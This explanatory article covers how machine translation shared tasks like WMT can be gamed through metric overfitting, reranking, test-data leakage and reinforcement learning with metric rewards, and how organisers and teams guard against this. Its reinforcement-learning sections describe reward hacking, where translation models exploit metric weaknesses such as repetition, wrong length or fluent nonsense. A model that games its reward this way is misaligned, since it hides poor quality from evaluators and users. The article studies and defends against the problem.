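# Gaming of machine translation leaderboards and the safeguards against it

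## Shared tasks, translation metrics and what counts as gaming

Machine translation is the automatic translation of text from one human language into another. A sentence usually has many acceptable translations, so researchers compare systems through competitions rather than marking them against an answer key. In these competitions, called shared tasks, teams run their systems on the same test data and the organisers rank the results. The main ones are held every year at the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), which began as a workshop in 2006. Its central competition, the General Machine Translation task, compares university models with commercial products across dozens of language pairs.

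Rankings need scores, which can come from people who read and judge the translations or from metrics (programs that score translations automatically). Human judgement is slower and more expensive, so organisers and developers both rely on metrics. Developers use them to build and select the systems that organisers later rank. Gaming means gaining rank by raising the score without a matching gain in quality. A team can do this in good faith by following a standard method that raises the score more than it improves the translations.

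### From source texts to a published ranking

*Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical round. The organisers first collected recent source texts, which were less likely to have been in a competing system's training data: news articles from February 2025, social media threads from March and April, and an amateur story that appeared online in April. For news, speech and social media, they used a program that estimates how hard a text is to translate, and kept the hardest documents. Translation agencies then produced references for most of the language pairs that human judges would evaluate. A reference is a translation, usually human, with which a metric compares a system's output.

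Teams translated the source texts, ran a script to check for missing documents and broken paragraph boundaries, and uploaded the results to a submission platform. The platform's leaderboard was anonymous so that nobody could publish a ranking early. The 36 teams sent in 96 submissions, and each team had a week after the deadline to name the one that would count. Each team also had to choose between a constrained track, which limited systems to 20 billion parameters and required public weights, and an unconstrained track with no limits. The organisers added 24 systems, mostly large language models (LLMs) such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

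Sixty systems were too many for human annotators to evaluate. The organisers therefore combined several metrics into one score, AutoRank, and used it to pick about 18 systems per language pair for human evaluation, with the first eight places going to constrained systems. Annotators scored the translations from these systems, and the organisers averaged the scores and tested the differences for statistical significance. A system's final place is therefore often a range, such as fifth to tenth. Systems that missed the cut received no human evaluation and kept their AutoRank position as their official result.

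The WMT25 organisers released an automatic ranking before the human results were ready. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) cautions that the order may favour teams that used reranking, meaning that they generated several candidate translations and submitted the one that a metric scored highest. For 2026, WMT (2026) announced that there would be no preliminary automatic ranking and that human judges would evaluate every primary submission apart from obviously broken ones. Teams had two weeks, from 18 June to 2 July, to translate in 23 language directions. WMT (2026) also describes a sister shared task that ranks metrics by how well they agree with the human scores.

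Teams have good reason to want a high ranking. The WMT26 task page recommends last year's top constrained system, Tencent's Hunyuan, as a starting point for new entrants and provides a tutorial, so other teams can build on it. Results also affect where money and effort go outside the competition. Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) write in *Contrastive ESA* that human evaluation ultimately decides research direction and deployment.

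Readers choosing a translation system mostly see the ranking, which can change with the choice of metric. *Hy-MT3* (Tencent Hunyuan Team, 2026) compared Tencent's new models with their rivals on the WMT26 test data, among other sets. It used two LLM judges, which are large language models prompted to score or compare translations. One was Tencent's own, TransRubric, and the other was an older one, GEMBA. On most of the WMT26 language pairs, Tencent's largest model scored well ahead of a competitor, Index-Translate-35B-A3B, under TransRubric (85.63 to 81.66), but slightly behind it under GEMBA (81.07 to 81.53).

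### How programs score a translation

The oldest metrics still in use count how much of the output also appears in a reference. Papineni and colleagues introduced BLEU (Bilingual Evaluation Understudy) in 2002 to get round the cost of human evaluation, as *TensorBLEU* (2025) recounts. BLEU works on n-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive words:

$$\mathrm{BLEU} = \mathrm{BP}\cdot\exp\left(\sum_{n=1}^{N} w_n \log p_n\right), \qquad \mathrm{BP}=\min\left(1,\; e^{\,1-r/c}\right)$$

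Here $p_n$ is the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in the reference, $c$ is the length of the output and $r$ is the length of the reference. *Languages Still Left Behind* (2025) gives the usual settings, in which $N$ is 4 and every weight $w_n$ is ¼. BLEU is then the geometric mean of the four precisions, multiplied by the brevity penalty, BP.

Suppose the reference is "The committee approved the new budget on Monday" and a system writes "The committee rejected the new budget on Monday". Seven of the eight words match, as do five of the seven word pairs, three of the six triples and two of the five runs of four. The product of those fractions is 0.125, its fourth root is 0.595, and the brevity penalty is 1 because the lengths are equal. BLEU is therefore 59.5 on the usual scale of 0 to 100, for a translation that reverses the meaning. "On Monday the committee passed the new budget"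 is a good translation, but its unsmoothed BLEU is zero because it shares no run of four words with the reference. In practice such zeros are rare because the program adds up the counts over the whole test set before it takes the mean, but BLEU still doesn't measure whether a translation preserves the meaning.

BLEU has two built-in safeguards against gaming. The first, clipping, lets a word in the output match only as often as it occurs in the reference. Without clipping, a system could get perfect precision by repeating one correct word, as *Grammar Accuracy Evaluation (GAE)* (2021) points out. The second, the brevity penalty, lowers the score of output that is shorter than the reference. Without it, a system could score well by outputting only the few words most likely to match. In the example above, the fragment "The committee approved the new" has perfect precision at every n-gram length,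 but the brevity penalty cuts its score to 54.9.

BLEU scores depend on how a program splits text into words, and for years papers reported scores computed with different, undisclosed procedures. Post's SacreBLEU (2018) standardized the procedure, which made scores comparable.

chrF replaces words with characters. It compares sequences of up to six characters and combines precision with recall, which is the share of the reference's sequences that the output reproduces. A right stem with a wrong ending therefore earns partial credit, a real advantage in languages with many inflected forms. At WMT25 the organisers relied on a variant of chrF alone for Bhojpuri and Maasai, because nobody had established that newer metrics work for those languages.

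The learned metrics COMET and MetricX came next. They are neural models that developers trained on past human ratings to predict the quality of a new translation, usually with the source text and a reference as further input. Unlike BLEU, they can recognise a paraphrase. COMET scores mostly fall between 0 and 1, while MetricX predicts an amount of error from 0 to 25, so a lower MetricX score is better.

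Quality estimation (QE) metrics, of which CometKiwi is the best known, score a translation using only the source text, without a reference. LLM judges such as GEMBA can do the same, with a prompt in place of special training. Because the references are secret while a shared task is running, a team cannot compute its BLEU or COMET score on the test set, but it can compute its CometKiwi score on every sentence before the deadline and choose its output accordingly. Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding does something similar for metrics that need a reference, by using the other candidate translations in its place.

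Researchers measure all these programs against human evaluation. In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), experts mark each error and label its type and severity, and a formula calculates a score from those labels. In Error Span Annotation (ESA), annotators mark each error span as minor or major and then give a score from 0 to 100 themselves.

*Hy-MT3* reproduces figures from the WMT26 organisers on how well various metrics agreed with human scores in eight language directions. Each figure below averages a correlation for single passages and an agreement measure for whole systems. A perfect score would be 1.

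| Metric | Kind | Uses a reference | Agreement with humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, prompted | LLM judge | no | 0.830 |
| chrF | character overlap | yes | 0.746 |
| COMET-22 | learned | yes | 0.736 |
| spBLEU (BLEU on word pieces) | word overlap | yes | 0.725 |
| GEMBA variant on Llama 3.3 70B | LLM judge | no | 0.697 |
| xCOMET-XXL | learned | yes | 0.681 |
| CometKiwi-22 | QE | no | 0.575 |

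The LLM judges range from best to middling, so using an LLM as the judge does not guarantee a good metric. The chrF metric, which simply counts matching character sequences, does slightly better than COMET, even though researchers adopted COMET because it agreed with people better than such counts did. This may be partly because developers have spent years tuning systems on COMET and related metrics and put far less effort into tuning them on chrF, but the figures alone cannot confirm that.

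### Goodhart's law

Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. The popular version, now known as Goodhart's law, is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. A simple example with invented numbers can show how this happens in translation.

Take three systems whose true quality, on a scale of 100, is 80 for A, 70 for B and 60 for C. A metric gives them 81, 68 and 62. It is off by a point or two each time, and it ranks them correctly. Now the team behind C has its system produce five candidates for every sentence and submits the one with the highest metric score. For a typical sentence the candidates look like this:

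| Candidate | True quality | Metric's error | Metric score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62 | −5 | 57 |
| 2 | 61 | +1 | 62 |
| 3 | 60 | −1 | 59 |
| 4 | 59 | −10 | 49 |
| 5 | 58 | +25 | 83 |

The averages are still 60 for quality and 62 for the score, but the team submits candidate 5. If the pattern holds across the test set, C's score rises from 62 to 83 and C overtakes A, while its quality falls from 60 to 58. The same metric mostly reflected quality when it compared systems, because quality varied by 20 points between them and the metric's error by only 4. Between the candidates for one sentence, quality varies by 4 points and the error by 35, so choosing the highest score mostly means choosing the largest error.

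By the same arithmetic, if the candidates had ranged in quality from 30 to 90, the top score would usually have belonged to a much better translation. Whether selection works depends on how the spread in quality compares with the spread in the metric's errors, and the spread in quality shrinks as systems improve.

Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (2026), in *In the Blind*, ran into the problem while building substitute references for WMT26. They generated about 80,000 candidate translations with seven models and scored them with MetricX, CometKiwi and xCOMET (a relative of COMET that also marks errors). Across the whole pool, the three metrics agreed closely, with correlations between 0.79 and 0.87, but mainly because all three separated usable output from broken output. When checked against human scores from WMT25, they identified the better of two translations only 56 to 58 per cent of the time,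 compared with 50 per cent by chance. When a combination of MetricX and CometKiwi was used to select the best translation for each of 3,277 documents, 145 of the selected translations were in the wrong language, mostly fluent Russian or Ukrainian where the task called for Kazakh, Belarusian or Armenian.

Stronger automatic judges agree with human choices more often, but the improvement is limited. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) took eight WMT25 translations of each source text and measured how often an evaluator's top choice was also the human top choice. For English into Chinese, learned metrics matched the human choice 14 to 18 per cent of the time, compared with about 12.5 per cent for a random pick. The best LLM judge matched it 22 per cent of the time for English into Chinese and 37 per cent for English into Russian.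 The team then used an LLM judge to choose its WMT26 entry, which was sensible given these results, although most of the picks would still differ from what people would have chosen.

### Four ways to a higher score

Much of what teams do with metrics is ordinary tuning, and they deserve any rank they gain from it. For example, a team can use CometKiwi to remove bad sentence pairs from its training data. The system then learns from cleaner examples, and both its score and its translation quality improve. The WMT25 organisers encouraged this by supplying CometKiwi scores for most of the training data they recommended.

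Metric overfitting occurs when the optimised metric rises more than quality does. It is usually unintentional and is a matter of degree, since quality often improves too. It becomes gaming when the excess ranks a system above a better one. At WMT25, eleven teams reported using MBR decoding and nine mentioned quality estimation, both accepted practices. Kocmi and colleagues had added an LLM judge to AutoRank partly to offset the advantage of reranking, but some participants had used the same kind of judge as a reward in training. The system that led the automatic ranking in all but one language pair did considerably worse with human judges.

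Reranking candidate translations by CometKiwi is ordinary tuning when the candidates differ widely in quality and overfitting when they do not. The CometKiwi score rises in both cases, so telling them apart requires human judgments, or at least a held-out metric (one not used to build or select the system).

To exploit a metric deliberately, a team must know of a flaw in it and use that flaw to raise its rank. Such flaws are not hard to find. *Languages Still Left Behind*, a study of translation benchmarks, includes dummy translations that only copy the names from the source text. This is a good way to test a benchmark, but submitting the same file to a competition under a team's name would be cheating. Intent is hard to prove because deliberately and accidentally inflated scores look the same, and only training records or an admission would show the difference. The published counts are not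 much help either. Seven of the 43 teams that registered for WMT25 "withdrew or were disqualified", a single figure that covers both. Intent matters when an organiser decides on a penalty, but the ranking is equally wrong in both cases.

Test data leaks when a system's training data includes the test texts and their translations, which the system can then reproduce from memory. Even a sound metric and human judges will rate the output highly, because it is good on those texts. Leakage therefore inflates the estimate of how well the system will translate unfamiliar text, which is what a ranking is supposed to measure. Human evaluation is the remedy for overfitting, but only fresh test data remedies leakage. Leakage can easily happen by accident. WMT publishes its test sets, references and human judgments after each round and recommends the old sets for development, so a 2026 model's high score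 on the 2024 test set is very weak evidence of its quality. Even new test sets can contain old text. The Japanese literary material at WMT25 consisted of two stories from 1938 and 1942, which the organisers chose partly because an online archive had only recently published them. A model could have been trained on copies of the stories from elsewhere, but not on the reference translations, which agencies made for the competition.

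## How a translation system is optimised for a metric

Researchers began tuning translation systems for BLEU the year after it appeared, and have since tuned them for COMET, MetricX and LLM judges. At first they used the metric only to set a few weights inside the system. Now they can also use it to choose the final output from a pool of candidates and to shape the model itself through its training data and objective.

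### Setting weights for BLEU

The statistical systems of the early 2000s chose a translation $e$ of a source sentence $f$ by adding up component scores, for example for fluency, closeness to the source and length:

$$\hat e=\arg\max_e \sum_m \lambda_m h_m(e,f)$$

The $h_m$ are the component scores and the $\lambda_m$ are their weights. Developers usually set the weights by maximum likelihood, which was only loosely connected to translation quality. In *Minimum Error Rate Training in Statistical Machine Translation* (2003), Franz Josef Och proposed instead choosing the weights that give the best score on the evaluation metric itself.

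Och's method starts with a list of candidate translations for each sentence in a development set that has references, and varies one weight at a time. Each candidate's total score is a linear function of that weight, so the top candidate changes only where two lines cross. For example, if two candidates score $2+\lambda$ and $3+0.5\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the weight, the second scores higher until $\lambda$ reaches 2, and the first scores higher after that. The program therefore needs to compute BLEU only once for each interval between crossings. It picks a weight from the interval with the best BLEU score and moves on to the next weight. The system then generates candidates with the new weights and repeats the process until no new ones appear. Och found that results were often significantly better when training used the final evaluation metric directly, and the method became routine.

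A ranking by BLEU therefore favoured teams that had tuned for BLEU. To find out whether the choice of metric made any difference to readers, the WMT organisers ran a pilot "tunable metrics" task in 2011, in which one fixed system was tuned for different metrics and people judged the output. In 2015 and 2016 they ran tuning tasks in which every participant received the same complete system and could change only its weights, so any difference in the human ranking had to come from the tuning. Entries in a modern shared task differ in model, training data and metric all at once, so their results cannot isolate the effect of the metric. Modern systems also have far more capacity to fit a metric's errors, because a language model has billions of weights to tune, while a statistical system typically had about a dozen.

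### Choosing among candidates

A language model can produce many different translations of the same sentence if it picks each next word at random, with likelier words coming up more often. QE reranking scores each of these candidates against the source and keeps the highest. If $C$ is the pool of candidates for source text $x$ and $q$ is the QE metric, the output is

$$\hat y=\arg\max_{y\in C}\, q(x,y)$$

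MBR decoding compares the candidates with one another. It takes a metric $u$ that normally needs a reference and lets every other candidate serve as the reference in turn:

$$\hat y=\arg\max_{y\in C}\ \frac{1}{|C|-1}\sum_{y'\in C,\; y'\neq y} u(y,y')$$

For three candidates, A, B and C, the metric might give 0.80 for A against B, 0.60 for A against C and 0.70 for B against C.

| Candidate | Scores against the other two | Mean |
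|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80, 0.60 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.80, 0.70 | 0.75 |
| C | 0.60, 0.70 | 0.65 |

B has the highest mean, so the program outputs B. Nobody knows the correct translation, but the candidates give an idea of what it probably looks like, and B is the safest choice if any of them might be right.

MBR decoding chooses a candidate based on the whole pool. Suppose the model also produces D, a near copy of C that scores 0.95 against C, 0.60 against A and 0.70 against B. The means are now 0.67 for A, 0.73 for B and 0.75 for both C and D, so it selects C or D, although C is no better than before. If C and D share a mistranslation, it ends up in the output. MBR decoding therefore offers some protection against a single odd candidate that the metric overrates, because that candidate is unlike the rest, but none against an error that the model makes most of the time. QE reranking has the opposite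 weakness, since it can select a candidate that the metric overrates even if no other candidate resembles it.

MBR decoding also takes a lot of computation. With 128 candidates and a metric that treats output and reference differently, it needs 16,256 comparisons per segment. Teams often shrink the pool first with QE reranking. *Laniqo at WMT25 General Translation Task* (Guttmann, Rostek and colleagues, 2025) describes such a pipeline, which the Polish company Laniqo built around a nine-billion-parameter model. The model generated 128 candidates for each segment, CometKiwi cut these to eight, and MBR decoding with xCOMET chose among the eight, which takes only 56 comparisons.

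The team scored its system after each step, without reference translations because these were still secret. It did not use ReMedy or MetricX for reranking. Lower MetricX scores are better.

| Step added | xCOMET | ReMedy | MetricX |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.7391 | 0.6322 | 10.43 |
| Training on pairs of better and worse translations | 0.7537 | 0.6405 | 9.54 |
| Similar human translations in the prompt | 0.7560 | 0.6411 | 9.53 |
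| QE reranking and MBR decoding | 0.8343 | 0.6435 | 9.28 |
| Rule-based repairs | 0.8339 | 0.6431 | 9.28 |

Reranking raised xCOMET about five times as much as training on pairs did, but it improved MetricX only about a quarter as much, a gain that was not statistically significant. Much of the jump in xCOMET is therefore probably overfitting, and Guttmann and colleagues warn that xCOMET may be biased here because they used it to select the output. The rule-based repairs restored web links, emojis and quotation marks. They slightly lowered two of the three scores, but the team kept them because users care about such details.

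The *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* shows a similar pattern with CometKiwi. For Japanese into Chinese, CometKiwi gave Laniqo's small model 0.579 and GPT-4.1 0.549. The ranking's two LLM judges favoured GPT-4.1, giving it 83.8 and 84.7 out of 100, compared with 63.1 and 62.1 for Laniqo's model. One judge was GPT-4.1 itself, but the gap was nearly as large with the other, a model from the company Cohere.

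Reranking is common. In the list of WMT25 submissions that Kocmi and colleagues published, eleven teams reported MBR decoding and nine mentioned quality estimation. Five teams did both, so 15 of the 36 teams reported at least one of the two. The true number may be higher, because the list relies on forms that the teams filled in and three entrants gave no information.

### Choosing by pairwise votes

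A team can ask an LLM judge which of two candidate translations is better, instead of scoring each one separately. For UvA-MT, the University of Amsterdam's WMT26 entry, Wu and colleagues had GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash each translate every text eight times, with an instruction each time to improve on the previous version. Gemini 3.5 Flash then compared the candidates in pairs.

The order in which two translations appear can change an LLM's choice, so the judge compared every pair twice, once in each order. Let $S[i,j]$ be 1 if candidate $i$ wins when it comes first and $j$ second, −1 if it loses and 0 for a tie. The total for candidate $i$ is then

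$$\mathrm{score}[i]=\sum_j S[i,j]-\sum_j S[j,i]$$

The judge first picked a winner from each model's eight translations, then compared each winner with the other model's candidates. This took 142 calls to the judge for each text, whereas a full tournament among all 16 candidates would have taken 240.

The team's test on WMT25 translations covered the order of all the candidates as well as the top choices. It measured this with Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs that a judge puts in the same order as people do, minus the share it puts in the opposite order. Perfect agreement would score 100 per cent, and random guessing would score near zero.

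| Evaluator | English into Chinese | English into Russian |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, pairwise | 22.4% | 30.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini, pairwise | 16.7% | 22.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, pairwise | 10.0% | 15.7% |
| Best learned metric (a large CometKiwi) | 5.2% | 8.6% |

Even the weakest of these judges did better than the best learned metric, but the choice of judge matters a great deal. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave inconsistent answers for about half of the pairs when their order changed, compared with 10 to 14 per cent for Gemini 3.5 Flash. The comparison is also slightly unfair to the learned metrics because it changes both the model and the method, so it does not show how well the same LLMs would do when scoring one translation at a time.

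In the final step, Gemini 3.5 Flash chose between its own best translation and GPT-5.4's, so any bias towards its own wording would skew the result. The test on WMT25 data did not check for this bias, because it measured agreement with people across a mix of systems.

All these selection methods leave the model unchanged, so someone who downloads a model because of its rank and has it translate each text once may get worse translations than the ones that earned the rank. Cohere avoided this problem at WMT26 by submitting its model's plain output, without MBR decoding, according to *North Small Translate* (Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues, 2026). The paper discloses that Kocmi also helps to organise the General Machine Translation task.

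### Training on translations that score well

A team can get part of the benefit of reranking without the extra computation by training the model on translations that a metric has selected. The simplest way is to filter the training data by QE score. Fifteen WMT25 teams reported elaborate filtering of this kind, using tools such as CometKiwi or an LLM judge. The *Hunyuan-MT Technical Report* (2025) describes how Tencent filtered web data with CometKiwi for its 2025 translation model, then filtered about three million further pairs with both CometKiwi and an LLM judge. In a smaller, more selective set of about 268,000 pairs, human experts checked the examples whose scores varied widely between evaluation rounds.

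*Aligning Neural Machine Translation Models* (2023) includes a comparison of two systems that both went through reinforcement learning on data filtered with a QE version of COMET. Filtering the data for the earlier supervised training as well raised the score on that QE metric from 41.0 to 45.0 and the COMET score from 85.4 to 86.8. BLEU, which was not used for filtering, rose only from 35.37 to 35.55. This small rise gives the other gains little support, but it doesn't prove them false, because BLEU often misses good paraphrases.

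Teams now also use metrics to create training data. The *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes how Google did this for TranslateGemma, a set of open translation models. For each language pair, the team took a million source texts and had Gemini 2.5 Flash translate each one twice, once with the most probable words and once with random sampling. It kept the texts where the random version beat the other by the widest margin on MetricX, because these seemed likely to gain most from sampling more translations. Gemini then produced 128 translations of each remaining text, and the team used MetricX to select the ones to train on.

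Preference tuning also uses the translations that score badly. The model learns from pairs, each with a better translation $y_w$ and a worse one $y_l$ of the same source $x$. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), the best-known method, training minimises

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_0(y_w|x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_0(y_l|x)}\right]\right)$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability the model now gives to a translation, $\pi_0$ is the probability it gave before this training, $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ controls the strength of the effect. The value falls as the better translation becomes more probable relative to the worse one. The formula has no term for how much better $y_w$ is, so a pair in which the metric prefers one translation only slightly, or by mistake, counts the same in training as a pair with an obvious difference.

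Direct Quality Optimization, a variant of Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) described in the *Proceedings of the Tenth Conference on Machine Translation*, replaces the human preferences originally used in DPO with a quality estimation (QE) metric. Training on some of a model's languages also improved translation in the others, and human evaluation confirmed the improvement. This suggests that the model learned something general about translation as well as the metric's biases.

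Laniqo built its preference pairs with MBR decoding. Its model translated 10,000 English documents 64 times each, and the team used COMET to rank the candidates for each document by their average similarity to the rest. It took the 1st, 32nd and 64th as good, middling and bad examples. Candidates this far apart in the ranking are more likely to differ in real quality than neighbours are. The team trained with contrastive preference optimisation (CPO), a relative of DPO that drops $\pi_0$ and adds a term to keep the good translation probable. It then chose the version of the model saved during training that had the highest COMET score on WMT24++, a test set based on WMT's 2024 source texts.

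Metrics also influence which experiments a team abandons. Laniqo tried special handling of names, grammar correction for transcribed speech, and separate prompts for different kinds of text, but dropped all three because the automatic scores were inconsistent or got worse. Such decisions push a system towards whatever scores well on the metric, although they are rarely counted as optimisation.

Cohere made its pairs by correcting its model's mistakes. The model translated a text, a second model marked the errors, and a third fixed them. Cohere repeated the last two steps up to ten times, stopping once no major error remained. The corrected version became the better translation of the pair and the original draft the worse one, so the model learned from its own typical errors, provided the second model could find them. This raised the average score on WMT25 data from 76.2 to 80.1, by far the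 largest gain after basic training. However, the score came from an LLM judge, and Cohere had used the same judging prompt with various models throughout the project.

The WMT25 organisers listed thirteen teams that used preference tuning, though not necessarily with a metric, and only two that reported reinforcement learning. The boundary between the two methods isn't always clear. The organisers put Tencent's Shy-hunyuan-MT, which led the automatic ranking, under preference tuning, but *Shy-hunyuan-MT at WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a second phase that used reinforcement learning.

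### Reinforcement learning with a metric as the reward

In reinforcement learning, the model generates translations, a program gives each one a numerical reward, and training makes high-reward translations more probable. For mathematics or programming, the program can check whether an answer is right. Translation has no single right answer, so *MT-R1-Zero* (2025) uses translation metrics as the reward, together with a check on the output's format.

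That system and several of Tencent's use a method known as Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model translates the same text several times, and the program compares each reward $r_i$ with the others in the group:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

A positive $A_i$ makes that translation more probable and a negative one makes it less probable. Rewards of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.7 give $A_i$ values of about −1.4, 0, 1.4 and 0. Rewards of 0.69, 0.70, 0.71 and 0.70 give the same values, because the formula divides by the spread of the rewards. When a model's translations are all about equally good, most of the difference in reward may be metric error, and the formula scales it up to the same size as a large difference in quality.

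Reinforcement learning can overfit to the metric more than reranking can. Reranking only selects from outputs the model already produces. Reinforcement learning shifts the model towards high rewards thousands of times, so it can produce outputs that the original model would almost never have generated. Researchers call it reward hacking when these outputs earn high rewards without being good translations.

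*Translation with Thought* (2026) gives a response 1 if its format is right and −1 if it is wrong, then adds a quality score between 0 and 1. This score comes from BLEU, COMET or CometKiwi, or from BLEU combined with one of the other two. Even a terrible translation in the right format (at least 1) therefore scores higher than a perfect one in the wrong format (at most 0). The model learns the format quickly, and after that the quality score alone determines which translations it learns to prefer.

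Mixing different kinds of metric makes reward hacking harder, because an output has to exploit all of them at once. *Omnilingual MT* (2026), which covers 1,600 languages, bases half of its final reward on chrF++ (chrF with added word matches) and half on MetricX. A learned metric such as MetricX can overrate fluent nonsense, but chrF++ scores such text low because it shares few character sequences with the reference. Training also penalises the system for moving too far from its starting model, which limits how far it can exploit the reward. In earlier experiments with BLEU and chrF++ alone, training on narrow, repetitive instructions improved results on similar material but not on anything else.

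TranslateGemma's reward has five parts:

- MetricX, used without a reference.
- AutoMQM, a model that marks errors in the manner of MQM and had learned from WMT human ratings of 2020 to 2023.
- chrF, the only part that uses a reference.
- A naturalness judge, which is the starting model itself with a prompt to mark phrases that do not sound like a native speaker's.
- A general reward model for other abilities, such as reasoning and following instructions.

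AutoMQM and the naturalness judge mark particular words, so training can discourage those words without penalising the rest of the sentence. The chrF score is not fully independent of MetricX, because it measures similarity to machine translations that were selected earlier using MetricX.

The largest TranslateGemma model reduced the MetricX error from 4.04 to 3.09 on a test set of 55 language pairs. The COMET score, which was not part of the reward, rose from 83.1 to 84.4. The *TranslateGemma Technical Report* takes this as a sign that the gains carry over to other metrics. That is reasonable, although COMET and MetricX were both trained on WMT human ratings and can share the same weaknesses. Human experts found improvement in seven of ten language pairs but a clear decline for Japanese into English, where the model mistranslated more names.

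### How Tencent changed its reward

Tencent's reports on four generations of models show how one team adjusted its reward over time. They are the *Hunyuan-MT Technical Report*, the *HY-MT1.5 Technical Report* (2025), *Hy-MT2* (2026) and *Hy-MT3*.

| Model | What raises the reward | What guards against reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Hunyuan-MT, September 2025 | xCOMET, an LLM judge, and key terms that match the reference | Penalty for repetition |
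| HY-MT1.5, December 2025 | An LLM's scores for accuracy, fluency, consistency, cultural fit and readability | None described |
| Hy-MT2, May 2026 | An LLM judge that deducts points for each error | Zero for severe repetition or mixed languages, and a length penalty |
| Hy-MT3, November 2026 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

The first model's reward included matching terms because xCOMET mostly reflects overall meaning and can miss a wrong technical term. It included the repetition penalty because models tended to repeat themselves in the later stages of reinforcement learning, which could make training collapse. A related model, Hunyuan-MT-Chimera, reads six candidate translations and writes a new one that combines them. This resembles reranking, but Chimera can produce a translation that was not among the candidates. Its reward also included xCOMET, the LLM judge and the repetition penalty.

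Including xCOMET in the reward makes later xCOMET scores hard to interpret. On the WMT25 test set, the seven-billion-parameter Hunyuan-MT model scored 0.602 on xCOMET, and Google's far larger Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 0.551. The *HY-MT1.5 Technical Report*, which gives these figures, compares the models only on xCOMET and CometKiwi. Tencent had trained Hunyuan-MT to raise its xCOMET score and had used CometKiwi to filter its data, so neither metric was held out for that model.

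In HY-MT1.5, Tencent replaced the mixture with an LLM that scores five separate qualities, in order to give the model more precise feedback. Hy-MT2 moved closer to MQM. Its judge starts at 100 and deducts 10 to 20 points for each major error and 2 to 5 for each minor one. Output in the wrong language gets zero. Tencent then subtracts a penalty to stop the model from exploiting the reward with translations that are far too short or too long:

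$$P=\min\left(0.5\times\frac{|L_{\mathrm{ref}}-L_{\mathrm{out}}|}{L_{\mathrm{ref}}},\;0.5\right)$$

$L_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the length of the reference and $L_{\mathrm{out}}$ the length of the output. Suppose a translation has one major error that deducts 15 points and one minor error that deducts 3. Its quality score is 82, or 0.82 on the scale used in training. If it has 50 words and the reference has 40, the length penalty is 0.125, which leaves a reward of 0.695. The penalty discourages padding and truncation, but it can also lower the reward for good translations. A flawless translation that is a fifth longer than the reference loses 0.1, the same as the smallest deduction for a major error. The penalty therefore pushes the model towards the reference's length, whether or not that length suits the text.

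*Hy-MT3* describes no training method or reward. It presents Tencent's own LLM judge, TransRubric, and mentions guiding model development as one reason for having such a judge. A team that compares versions of its model by TransRubric and keeps the highest-scoring one is optimising for TransRubric, even if the judge never serves as a reward. An organiser who asks teams only about their training rewards would miss this kind of optimisation.

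### When the judge is weak

An LLM judge used as a metric still makes errors, and these may be concentrated in particular languages. After preference tuning, Cohere trained its model by reinforcement learning with an LLM judge as the reward. The average score on WMT25 data barely changed, from 80.1 to 80.0. Accuracy of meaning improved, but translation into a few languages with little training data got worse. Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues attribute this decline to the judge's weakness in those languages. A short final round of preference tuning, aimed at the affected languages and a few other problems, raised the average to 81.8.

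## Translation errors that metrics fail to punish

Under every metric, some errors lower a translation's score only slightly or not at all. This does little harm while systems seldom make such errors. It matters more when a system is optimised for the metric, because a candidate translation with one of these errors can outscore a sound one through a minor advantage such as smoother wording. Researchers look for these errors by optimising a system heavily for one metric and reading its output. Most of these experiments date from 2022 to 2024 and used older versions of the metrics, but tests in 2025 and 2026 still found several of the same weaknesses.

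### Scrambled word order under BLEU

BLEU counts matching runs of up to four words, regardless of where they appear in the sentence. Take the reference "The committee approved the new budget on Monday" and the output "On Monday the committee passed the new budget". Ignoring capitals, the output consists of four chunks, "on Monday", "the committee", "passed" and "the new budget". Rearranging these chunks in any of the 24 possible orders loses no matches, so "the new budget the committee on Monday passed" scores at least as well as the original output.

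In 2006, Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn, in *Re-evaluating the Role of Bleu in Machine Translation Research*, gave the general formula. An output of $k$ words, with $b$ word pairs that match a reference, has at least

$$(k-b)!$$

orderings with a similar score. Their example from a 2005 evaluation has 18 words and punctuation marks and 10 matching pairs, which gives 8!, or 40,320, orderings. One of them begins "which will he was, when taken Appeared calm". Some longer translations had more than $10^{73}$. Words that match nothing are also interchangeable, so "black" and "helicopters" would have scored the same as "when" and "taken".

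If so many versions share a BLEU score, some must be worse than others, so a higher score cannot guarantee a better translation. This argument does not depend on anyone submitting the scrambled versions, which modern, fluent systems do not produce. The number of possible orderings does shrink as a translation gets closer to the reference. Callison-Burch and colleagues also found the problem in real output, where two systems translated a sentence about Iran boycotting a conference. The first translation matched more single words, 27 to 24, but lost the boycott altogether, and judges gave it 2s and 3s out of 5. They gave the second, which conveyed everything in different words, 4s and 5s.

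### Wrong numbers and names under COMET

Learned metrics can give high scores to valid paraphrases, but they can score a translation with a wrong year in much the same way. In *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Amrhein and Sennrich (2022) generated 100 random translations for each of about 1,000 sentences in each direction between German and English. They then used MBR decoding with different metrics to select among the candidates. One German sentence reports that a musician called Green left his band in 1970. Decoding with a variant of chrF selected a translation with the right year, while decoding with COMET selected one that gave 1980. In another case, decoding with COMET selected a translation that misspelled the name of the Algerian president Tebboune as "Tebboene".

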